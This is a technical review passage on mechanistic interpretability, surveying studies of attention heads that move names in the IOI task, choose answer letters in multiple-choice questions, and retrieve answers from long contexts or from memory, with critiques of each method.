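Xu suggests that in Pythia, earlier heads determine the answer before the name-mover candidates read it. Another explanation is redundancy, since removing the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates together did far more damage than removing either group alone, as described earlier. GPT-2 small behaves similarly. Xu says name movers matter most in that model, yet removing its three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, so they might also have looked unimportant in Xu's test. The head type with the largest ablation effect may just have the fewest substitutes.

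The screens also don't measure what a head writes. In GPT-2 small, name movers and negative name movers both attend to the correct name, so a screen based on attention could select both, and ablating them together would partly cancel their effects. Wang and colleagues separated them by their effect on the logits and then by the copying test. Xu's screen uses neither. The name-mover screen also sets no minimum amount of attention, so a head can pass when both attention weights are tiny, as long as the ratio between them is high. Pythia's top candidate, head 13.1, attends about 20 times as much to the correct name as to the repeated one, but Xu's general screen classes it as a head that mainly attends to the first token.

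The two studies also average over different sentences when they ablate. Xu's sentences all repeat a name, so their mean could keep part of the signal that Wang and colleagues removed by using sentences with three different names. Heads that detect the repetition may therefore look less important in Xu's results than they are.

I think Xu's results show that the importance of each attention pattern varies a lot between models. They don't show that the models use different algorithms, and they are compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that similar functions recur within the Pythia family.

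*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found another difference between model families. Three Qwen2.5 models lost 80% of their logit difference when one head was removed, while three Pythia models lost that much only when two to five were removed. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, so disabling one shared set disrupts them all. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets, so a single ablation can affect half of them. The difference between the families therefore probably reveals little about which heads supply the name.

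In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in layer 0. Ablating all of that layer's heads also cut accuracy on factual questions by more than 90%, which suggests that they do basic processing that most tasks need. Venkatesh compared the top head with random heads from the middle layers, which doesn't rule this out. Venkatesh also ranked the heads using only 20 sentences per model.

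## Which heads choose the letter in a multiple-choice question?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce that option's symbol, usually a letter. Suppose a prompt asks "What color is corn?", lists "A. grey", "B. yellow", "C. blue" and "D. pink", and ends with "Answer:". A head that copied the answer as name movers copy names would write "yellow", but the model has to write "B". So something in the model must link the chosen option to its letter.

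A model can have some of the knowledge needed to answer a question but fail to link the answer to its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, on the exam-style questions of the MMLU benchmark. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the options' texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with letters and 65% with texts. It was the only one of the three to beat guessing on an artificial task that asks which option matches a given word.

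### Content gatherers and correct-letter heads

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Lieberum and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find which of its components raise the correct letter's logit above the average of the four letters. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks made up 80% of the total positive contribution. Inserting the outputs of all 45 components from a prompt with a different answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that answer.

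The heads fell into four rough groups. Correct-letter heads attend from the last position to the label of the right option and raise the logit of that letter. One of them, 40.62, had the largest direct effect of any component. A second group attends mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and a third attends to all four letters about equally. The fourth group attends to the last few tokens and may amplify information that is already there.

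The residual stream at an option's label can't show whether that option is right, because the label comes before the option's text and heads can attend only to the current and earlier tokens. If option B is "yellow", the stream at "B" could record whether option A was right, but not whether "yellow" is. A correct-letter head's query at the last position therefore has to specify which label to attend to.

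Path patching into these queries identified a second class of heads, the content gatherers. The most important is 24.18. Content gatherers attend from the last position to the final tokens of the right option's text and copy information from those tokens to the last position. Head 24.18 has little direct effect on the letter, but patching its output changes the answer a lot because it affects where the correct-letter heads attend. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit affect the name movers' attention in a similar way. This part of the analysis was preliminary and did not explain how the content gatherers come to attend to the right option.

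### A place in the list or a particular letter?

To see what the correct-letter heads match, Lieberum and colleagues collected the heads' queries at the last position and their keys at the four labels on 1,024 prompts. They subtracted the averages and kept only the three directions along which the data varied most. Attention computed from these three dimensions worked as well as the original when they patched it into other prompts. Three is the smallest number of dimensions in which four points can all be equally far apart. In head 40.62, the keys for A, B, C and D formed a regular tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the key of the right letter.

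On ordinary prompts, these directions could stand for "second item in the list" or for "the letter B". The researchers changed the prompts to tell the two apart. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the opening sentence. When the options were labelled with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

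The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but they were shorter, which weakens a head's preference for one label. Halving the length of both vectors, for example, would cut their dot product to a quarter. The heads therefore seem to use both a fairly general signal for an option's position in the list and a signal specific to the letters A, B, C and D.

With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly, and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to contribute. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers also had to change the format of the labels and the wording at the end of the prompt.

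### Position first, symbol later

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) looked for the layer at which the answer is settled in three smaller open models. The researchers took two versions of a question that had the correct option in different places, and copied the residual stream at the last token position from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the stream after layer 24 was enough to change the answer. A single attention head accounted for most of that layer's effect. The same layer mattered for a simple colour-copying task and for HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, although Olmo is much less accurate on HellaSwag.

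Later layers then raised the logit of the chosen letter. Only one to four heads per layer, out of 32, had a noticeable direct effect on any of the letters. The MLP blocks raised all four letters about equally, so they didn't help select one. In Chinchilla, by contrast, most of the important MLP blocks favoured one or two particular letters.

Unusual labels took more layers to process. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens showed Olmo first giving some probability to A, B, C and D, then switching abruptly to the labels in the prompt at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same at layer 23. Olmo didn't go through this intermediate stage with the labels 1 to 4, but patching between lettered and numbered prompts also pointed to layer 29 rather than layer 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that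 position. If so, the head in layer 24 could do the same job for any set of labels.

Tests on two other models support this order of events. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear classifiers (probes) to read the winning option from the residual stream on school science questions. They then shuffled the labels but left the options in place. Just after the last option, in the middle layers, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new label. Close to the point where the model answers, they could identify only its label.

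A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it in that form. When Wong and colleagues patched the directions that these probes read, the effect was negligible just after the last option and large only at the final token, an opening bracket.

### When the label changes

Even small changes to the labels can have large effects. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models that answer questions about images. They combined four sets of labels, four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options, which gave 48 formats. They also rotated the options so that any preference for a particular position would cancel out. When the format changed, one model, LLaVA-OV, went from second-worst to best on a dataset, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 percentage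 points.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy came from how text was split into tokens. Certain tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never appears in the prompt. In formats where this happened, average accuracy fell by 43.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and by 30.6% in LLaVA-OV, but rose slightly in Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL. A head that reads and copies labels may appear not to generalise only because the token it normally reads is missing.

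Rosenthal and colleagues also picked out heads that attend strongly to the labels on the V*Bench dataset. For each label set, they measured the gap between the highest and second-highest attention weights on the labels. Label sets with a wider gap tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93. The same heads gave the same correlation on a second dataset, A-OKVQA, so their behaviour carries over to some extent. But the correlations come from only five label sets on V*Bench and four on A-OKVQA, where accuracy ranged only from 85.7% to 87.6%. They also don't show that the wider gap caused the better answers.

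How often a model has seen a label in training doesn't seem to fully explain accuracy either. Spelled-out Greek letters, which are rare as labels, gave higher accuracy than numbers or Roman numerals.

### Heads that read the end of an option

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for heads that choose between options by their content. Their select-and-copy heads mostly attend to the line break after the right option, where the model has already read the option's text. They score option i with a single head as follows:

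score of option i = q · kᵢ

Here q is the head's query at the last position and kᵢ is its key at the line break after option i. Both are taken before rotary position encoding, a step that rotates queries and keys so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. The option with the highest score is the head's answer. The researchers chose the best head on 5% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. These are the accuracies for two base versions of Llama 3.1:

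| Dataset | 8B, model's output | 8B, best head | 70B, model's output | 70B, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| CosmosQA | 80.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.5% | 56.1% | 18.9% | 68.7% |

The 18.9% is lower than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The prompts contained no instructions and included two extra options that were never correct, "None of the above" and "I don't know", so part of the gap probably reflects trouble with the format. The head was also not always more accurate than the model's output. In Llama 3 70B, the head scored 74.5% on MMLU and the output scored 75.3%.

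The score also differs from the head's real attention because it leaves out the position encoding, so a head can score the right option highest and still attend more to another one. Ablation is better evidence that the model uses these heads. When Tulchinskii and colleagues zeroed all the heads that scored above chance in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

Some of the heads worked well across datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads 16.19, 17.26, 17.29 and 18.9 beat the model's output on all four datasets and also ranked high on an artificial word-matching task. On that task, the best 20 heads scored at least 98.5% in each of four languages. But heads chosen on the artificial task did less well on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue, perhaps because answering those questions takes more than matching a word.

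The researchers also measured the share of questions answered correctly both before and after they shuffled the options. On HellaSwag, this was 22.5% for the 8B model and 54.3% for the head method. However, they chose the best head separately for each order, so this doesn't test whether a single head works for both.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, provide stronger causal evidence for individual heads. They gave models a misleading argument for a wrong option, then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a neutral version of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the output of head 17.24 raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points, while replacing that of any other head raised it by at most 12. Replacing only head 17.24's attention pattern raised it by 42 points, so the argument worked mainly by changing which option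 the head attended to. This head also attends mostly to the line breaks after the options, and Sun and colleagues consider it closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads.

They then tested every head again on a different task, with three options and no persuasion, where extra context made one option clearly right. Head 17.24 was again the strongest of 1,024. Inserting its output from the prompt with the extra context changed the answer to the right one on 44.6% of 500 questions. The heads they had identified in Gemma 3 12B, Olmo 2 7B and Qwen3 4B also ranked between first and third, although the two Qwen heads changed only 6.0% and 1.4% of answers. This is good evidence that the same heads help to choose between options in more than one task.

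### Putting the question last

All of these prompts put the question before the options, as *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) points out for the select-and-copy heads. With this order, the model can compute whether "yellow" is correct by the end of that option and mark it there, so a later head only has to find the mark. If the options came first, the model could not mark "yellow" this way, because nothing computed there can depend on a question that comes later.

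Models seem to use a mark of this kind when the question comes first. Wong and colleagues found a direction at the line breaks that separates right options from wrong ones. In one test, they gave a wrong option the value a right one has along this direction, and gave the right option the value of a wrong one. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, this raised the logit of the wrong option's symbol by 87% of the difference between prompts where that symbol is right and prompts where it is wrong. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 45%. Sun and colleagues similarly found one direction in the keys at these line breaks that largely determines which option the heads in their study read.

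In an experiment with Llama 3 models, moving the question to the end of the prompt barely changed which heads contributed most directly to the right letter. The experiment covered three combinations of model and question type, including a 70-billion-parameter model on school science questions, all with at least 90% accuracy with the question in either position. For each position, the comparison used the heads that together made up 80% of the direct effect on the right letter. The heads with the largest effects were the same and ranked the same, and very few heads appeared in only one of the two lists.

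These heads can therefore help to produce the right letter even when no option carries a mark of correctness, so the mark can't be the only mechanism. The model may still work differently in the two orders. They are most likely to differ in how the model chooses the option, but the lists rank only direct effects, so they could easily omit a content gatherer such as Chinchilla's head 24.18.

The same head could also receive different signals. If the question comes first, the key at the end of an option might encode that the option is right. If the question comes last, the key might encode only the option's content, and the query would have to encode what the question asks for. The correct-letter heads could work identically in both cases, because they need only information about which option was selected.

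Requiring high accuracy in both orders excludes cases where moving the question greatly reduced accuracy, such as one type of question on which Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2%. Nearly identical lists of heads in the successful cases therefore don't show whether the model used the same heads when it failed. Patching queries and keys separately in each order would test more directly whether the signals are the same.

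## Which heads fetch an answer from the context, and which from memory?

In the tasks so far, the answer was somewhere in the prompt. A model can also answer from what it learned in training. For example, it can answer "boxer" when asked for Mike Tyson's occupation, without a passage to read. If the prompt includes a passage that describes him as a firefighter, the model has two possible answers, one from the context and one from memory. Researchers have looked for the heads responsible for each, often in prompts thousands of tokens long.

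### Counting how often a head copies

The usual test is called needle-in-a-haystack. Researchers insert a short answer (the needle) at a random point in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and then ask the model about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to score heads by how often they seem to copy. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out the rule step by step. Each time the model generates a token, find the token in the prompt that the head attends to most. If that token lies in the needle and is the same as the one the model generates, the head has retrieved it. The score is the share of the needle that the head retrieves:

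retrieval score = (needle tokens the head retrieves) / (all needle tokens)

A head that retrieves six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6 on that prompt, and its final score combines many prompts.

Every long-context model that Wu and colleagues tested had these retrieval heads, which made up less than 5% of its heads. When a model was trained further, as with a Llama 2 7B extended to longer texts and the chat version of Qwen, it used the same retrieval heads as the original. In Llama 2 7B, 12 retrieval heads attended to the answer whatever the context, and the other retrieval heads did so only in some contexts. Masking the retrieval heads made the model hallucinate, while masking other heads at random made little difference. Masking the retrieval heads greatly impaired step-by-step reasoning, which requires the model to keep referring back to earlier text, but had less effect when the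 model answered directly from its own knowledge.

The retrieval score doesn't measure what a head writes. GPT-2 small's negative name movers attend to the correct name and lower its logit. A head that attended to needle tokens and lowered their logits could still get a high retrieval score if the model gave the right answer anyway.

Evidence on whether these heads carry over to other data is mixed. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the retrieval heads a model learns from synthetic training data overlap strongly with those it learns from real data. But *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper as evidence that heads chosen by the copying score transfer poorly between domains.

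### Scoring heads by how they read for a question

Zhang and colleagues made two changes to the search. They replaced the artificial needle test with realistic questions about long texts, and they stopped requiring the head to copy anything. Their score measures how much attention the words of the question pay to the relevant passages:

query-focused score = (1/|q|) × Σ attention from question tokens to tokens in the relevant passages

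Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so the method needs only examples in which someone has marked the relevant passages. Seventy examples from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, were enough to choose heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

Masking the top 32 of these heads, about 3% of the total, made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though those heads were chosen using the needle test. Eight heads were on both lists, whereas two random lists of 32 would share one on average. The overlap is therefore greater than chance, but the two methods select mostly different heads.

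Zhang and colleagues also used the new heads to rank passages by how much attention each received from them, then gave the model only the top passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, this improved results by over 10% compared with supplying the whole text, both on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, which tests claims about books. They chose the heads for CLIPPER using LongMemEval, so the same heads were useful for quite different questions. On LongMemEval, the top ten passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3% for a similar method that uses all the model's heads.

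The gains were smaller on BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.7 with the selected heads and 48.5 with all heads. With the 70-billion-parameter version, asking the model to rank small batches of passages averaged 51.9, better than using the selected heads (50.1) or all heads.

These results show that the heads are good at finding relevant text, but show less clearly that they carry the answer. The score measures attention from the question, before the model has written anything, so a head could mark the right passage for later heads to read, much as the early heads in the IOI circuit mark the repeated name.

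### Finding heads when there is nothing to copy

Gema and colleagues address the gap in the copying score by measuring what each head writes. Their method, LOCOS, starts with the per-token contributions to the answer's logit described earlier. For each correct token in the model's answer, it adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts those from the rest of the text, scaled down to the needle's length:

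score = Σ needle − (needle length / length of the rest) × Σ rest

In the earlier illustration, the 12 needle tokens contribute 4.7 and the other tokens contribute 0.23 after scaling down, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. A head that contributed equally to the answer from every position would score zero, because the two terms would cancel. The final score is an average over the correct answer tokens from all trials in which the model got more than half of the answer's words right.

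NoLiMa is a needle test that the model can't solve by matching words, because the question may share none with the needle. The model has to work out the answer from the needle's meaning. The copying score is of little use on this test. The highest-scoring head averages 0.97 on the ordinary needle test but only 0.03 on NoLiMa, because the needle token it attends to is rarely the one the model generates.

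The experiments covered Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo 3.1 at 32 billion. To disable a head, Gema and colleagues replaced its query vector with the head's average query over 50 trials and left its keys, values and output matrix unchanged. One appendix instead describes setting the queries to zero. The usual mean ablation replaces the head's output. With the query replaced instead, the head still reads and writes, but the question no longer directs its attention, which becomes roughly even across the text.

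They measured the results with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the correct answer share in the same order. A score of 1 means that the whole correct answer appears. On 800 new NoLiMa trials, the intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. The table gives its score after they disabled the top 5 or 50 of its 1,152 heads:

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads | 50 heads |
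|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score on ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads also reduced the scores of four of the other five models to nearly zero, and Qwen3-32B's score to about 0.1.

A score of zero could mean that the ablation broke the model altogether, so the researchers also tested the ablated model on naming a city's country, popular trivia and simple sums. Accuracy stayed close to normal, which shows that the model doesn't need these heads for everything it does. The same ablation lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa, so some of the selected heads also help with literal copying.

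### Is it the writing that matters?

One control replaced each contribution in the formula with the attention weight alone. If what a head writes matters, this should pick worse heads. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads ranked by attention left a score of 0.148, and in Qwen3-32B it left 0.346, compared with 0.077 for LOCOS. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo.

Gemma-3-27B showed the opposite result. The score was 0.118 after disabling the 20 heads chosen by attention alone, and 0.369 after disabling the 20 chosen by LOCOS. The tuned-lens correction discussed earlier only partly reduced this difference, so the missing effect of later layers can't fully explain it.

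The control also shows that, in Qwen3-8B, about half of LOCOS's improvement over the copying score comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text on NoLiMa prompts, without looking at what the heads write. The best copying list removes 0.109 of the original 0.401, the attention-only contrast removes 0.253, and LOCOS removes all 0.401.

A second control addresses possible circularity. LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them might lower ROUGE-L even if they have nothing to do with retrieval. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as strongly promoting the answer using text outside the needle, and ROUGE-L stayed close to normal.

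This helps, but less than it seems to. A head can also score below zero by lowering the answer's logit when it reads the needle, and disabling such heads might offset the loss of helpful ones. Replacing the query may also have little effect on a head that reads broadly from the haystack, because its attention was already fairly even. Replacing the outputs of these heads would be a stricter test.

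The 50 heads are also better evidence as a group than individually. The top ten barely overlap with those from activation patching, and Gema and colleagues recommend treating the full list as collectively important.

They also tested the same heads on two benchmarks that were not used to select them. MuSiQue asks questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. BABILong tests whether a model can track people and objects through a story. In one example, Daniel picks up a football and walks to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the football is. With 50 LOCOS heads disabled, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

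Disabling the heads LOCOS picked lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of the twelve pairings of six models with two benchmarks. Disabling random heads changed it by more than 0.05 in only one. But LOCOS picked the most damaging heads in only six pairings. On MuSiQue, the copying heads mattered more than the LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo, perhaps because those questions also need some literal copying. These results are good evidence that a group of heads found on one kind of prompt also matters on others, most clearly in Qwen3, but they don't show that each head does the same job on the other prompts.

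### Do the same heads work on every token?

All these methods average over many prompts, which could hide changes from one generated token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) applies the copying rule to each generated token separately. A head is active at a given step if the needle token it attends to most is the one the model is about to generate. The paper uses random strings of characters as answers to rule out memorised needles.

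In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, with a standard deviation of 7.7. Over the whole test, 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at least once. The Jaccard index between the active heads at one step and the next was 0.28, and in the four other models it ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

These figures overstate the turnover somewhat, because the number of active heads varies widely and two sets of very different sizes always have a low index. A head also counts as inactive even if its attention to the right token is only slightly below its attention to another.

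In this model, at least, Lin and colleagues' results fit a fixed pool of about 100 retrieval heads, with different heads active on different tokens. They argue against such a pool because the active heads had a Jaccard index of only 0.12 with the model's 100 highest-ranked retrieval heads overall. But with 13 active heads, the index could reach only about 0.13 even if all of them were in the top 100. A value of 0.12 implies that about 12 of the 13 usually are.

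Next, they ran each step once to find the active heads, masked those heads and generated the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking random heads or the heads with the best average scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 1 to 0 as they increased the number of masked active heads to 20. Other heads became active in response, including some with high average scores, but didn't restore the answer.

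The comparison favours the active heads, because the method selects them at the same step on which it tests them. It also masks however many heads are active at that step, while the other lists mask a fixed average number. Accuracy requires the whole random string, so one wrong token is enough to fail. The result shows that the heads reading the right token at a given step matter a lot at that step, but it doesn't rule out that other heads could do the same job.

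Choosing heads separately at each step helped modestly. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues used a small network to predict five useful heads from the model's final hidden state, then showed the model only the text those heads attended to. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.559 with this method and 0.510 with five fixed heads. Three other models gained at most 0.02, and Llama 3.2 3B did better with the fixed heads (0.539 against 0.499).

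Whether a model reasons in writing before answering also changes what its heads attend to. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B answered immediately, its retrieval heads attended to many records at once. When it reasoned in writing first, the selected heads mostly attended to the next record on its list.

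Disabling the top 32 heads in the first case changed the count by 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. Shan and colleagues chose heads separately for the two modes, so we can't tell from the attention patterns whether the same heads switch from reading broadly to reading one record at a time.

### Context heads and memory heads

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) compares the same heads in two situations to separate reading from the context from recalling from memory. In the open-book case, the prompt included a passage with a false answer, such as one saying that Tyson was a firefighter, and the model had to give that answer. In the closed-book case, the prompt had no passage and the model gave the true answer from memory.

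They scored each head with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind RelP, which traces the answer's logit back through the model. They kept only positive relevance, and took the difference:

D = average relevance open-book − average relevance closed-book

The 100 heads with the highest D are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads, named after the model's parameters, where its knowledge is stored. Because the heads are ranked by a difference, no head can be in both groups, and one that mattered equally in both situations would score close to zero and be in neither.

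Kahardipraja and colleagues tested the groups in Llama 3.1 8B by removing them. Removing 20 heads lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads barely changed it. They had chosen both groups using the NQ-Swap dataset, but removing them also lowered performance on TriviaQA, a separate dataset. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered performance about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by the copying method.

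Removing parametric heads had little effect when the model was given a passage, and slightly helped when the passage was false, presumably because the model's own knowledge then interfered less. But removing in-context heads also hurt answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads further. Some mainly process the question, which the model must do even without a passage, and these are most important in the middle layers. Others copy the answer from the passage, mostly in later layers.

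This division may also explain why Gema and colleagues could disable 50 heads without harming recall from memory. Their score selects heads that write the answer from the needle, and would tend to leave out heads that only read the question.

To test the copying heads directly, Kahardipraja and colleagues placed the title of a famous poem in an unrelated biography and forced the heads to attend to it. Llama 3.1 8B then produced the title with a recall of 93%, compared with 16% when they did the same to random heads. This fills the gap left by attention scores, because it fixes where the heads read and tests what they write. (The researchers tested the other heads by moving their outputs, called function vectors, into new prompts.)

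A simple classifier trained on the outputs of the copying heads could also predict whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.94 to 0.98 in three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, after reading a document and being asked where "llama" originates from, a model might answer "South America" or "Meta". The classifier attributed the first answer to memory and the second to the document.

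### An answer made of many small contributions

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a task that no model can do from memory. Each line of the prompt except the last gives a short sentence and a made-up label, for example "bar" after complaints and "foo" after pleasant remarks. The model must supply the label for the last sentence. Gao and Gao traced how Qwen3-4B does this and repeated most of the tests in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

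About 20 heads in the middle layers first write each sentence's type into the residual stream at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in the upper layers, the readers, attend to the labels of sentences of the same type as the new one and copy those labels.

To check these roles, Gao and Gao made small changes to the prompt and patched the readers' keys and values separately. Swapping the two labels throughout changed the answer mainly through the values, which hold the label. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other type changed the answer mainly through the keys, which hold the sentence type.

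Gao and Gao measure effects in nats; a lead of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing 20 readers together lowered the lead by 0.74 nats, but removing any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. A further 24 heads, which they call brakes, push against the label that came last. Removing these raised the lead by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

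No head in Qwen3-4B directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so if the heads' direct contributions produce a lead of 1.3 nats, at least seven heads must contribute (1.3/0.2 = 6.5). When the researchers changed the prompt so that the other label became correct, 14 heads accounted for half of the resulting change and 46 for 80% of it.

Small outputs don't fully explain why the work is spread across so many heads. Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers and multiplied the output of the remaining three. On one set of labels, multiplying by four reduced the loss only from 0.89 to 0.46 nats, and multiplying by eight made it worse. The removed heads must therefore have supplied something the other three lacked.

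#### Predicting attention on a new format

Gao and Gao also tried to predict how much attention each reader would pay to the matching labels. With constants that can't be separated combined into one, their formula is:

attention to matching labels = n·eᴸ / (n·eᴸ + (N − n) + C)

Here N is the number of labels in the examples and n is the number that match. L is how much more strongly the head attends to a matching label than to a non-matching one. C covers everything else the head might attend to, including the first token of the prompt, where many heads put unused attention. The formula is softmax with similar tokens grouped together. We need to test whether L and C stay the same for a head when the prompt changes.

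The researchers fitted the constants on prompts with twelve examples and two to six matching labels, then predicted attention on a format they hadn't used in fitting, with only one example of each type. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. That is fairly good for heads that put most of their attention on matching labels, but less impressive for the many that put only a few hundredths of it there.

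The formula failed on prompts with 18 examples. If eᴸ is 10 and C is 20, it predicts that attention will rise from 0.70 with 6 matches out of 12 to 0.76 with 9 out of 18. But a head's total attention to matching labels hardly rose. One reader in Qwen gave 0.18 to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so each label got less. The median errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads. A head's constants therefore carried over to fewer examples per type, but not to a longer prompt.

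Some readers also almost stop attending to the examples when no label repeats. One then puts 0.91 of its attention on the first token. When labels do repeat, a signal from heads that detect the repetition normally reduces the readers' attention to the first token, so they attend more to the examples. A search that uses only prompts without repeats could therefore miss these readers.

#### When the label has a meaning

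When the labels are ordinary words, the model can also draw on memory. If sentences about animals have the label "animal" and sentences about food have the label "food", the model can follow the examples or use what the words mean. Swapping the two labels makes the examples and the meanings favour different answers. In Qwen3-4B, the label that fit the examples led by 5.40 nats with the natural labels, but by only 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these numbers, 2.87, is the part of the lead that comes from the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part that comes from the words' meanings.

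Changing the labels also changed which heads mattered. To account for the part that follows the examples, Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads to their Qwen circuit, including readers that had hardly mattered with made-up labels. They suggest that many more heads can copy a familiar word than an arbitrary one.

The part that follows meaning mostly didn't pass through the circuit. Removing the MLP blocks outside the circuit caused a loss of 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with made-up ones, which suggests that much of this knowledge comes from MLP blocks. Attention heads also influenced the part that follows meaning, mainly by reducing it. When Gao and Gao removed the late heads outside the circuit, it grew by about 2 nats in all three models.

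## Do the indirect-object heads work the same way when the prompt changes?

Adding one sentence to the prompt so that both "Mary" and "John" repeat tests the three-step account of the IOI circuit. A model that used only those three steps would have no basis for favoring either name. Its logit difference should fall to about zero, and it should choose the wrong name about half the time.

Wang and colleagues also describe the task with a different rule, which is to choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Under this rule, an extra "Mary" should change nothing, because John is still the one giving the drink. The two rules give the same answer on every ordinary IOI sentence, so only a changed prompt can distinguish them.

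### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues ran the first such test themselves. They took sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere together and John then gives something to Mary, and inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the giving. GPT-2 small's average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which "John" had the higher logit rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted the same remarks about John as a control, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text hurt performance only when it repeated Mary's name.

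Neither rule fits this result. A logit difference of 1.23 still makes "Mary" about 3.4 times as probable as "John", compared with about 35 times on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They left this pattern for later work.

In November 2024, Nainani and colleagues took up the question of whether the model copes with such prompts by reusing the same heads, by using them differently or by using other heads. Their DoubleIO prompts mention Mary twice before the blank, and their TripleIO prompts mention her three times. They measured the logit difference of the full model and of the original IOI circuit with everything else ablated:

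| | Standard IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each extra mention, but the circuit's preference doesn't. On TripleIO prompts, the circuit separates the names about as well as on standard prompts, and far better than the model it is meant to explain.

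### S2 hacking

The circuit does surprisingly well when both names repeat, given that it works by discarding repeated names. Nainani and colleagues trace this to the way the test isolates the circuit. They call their explanation S2 hacking, after S2, the position of the second "John".

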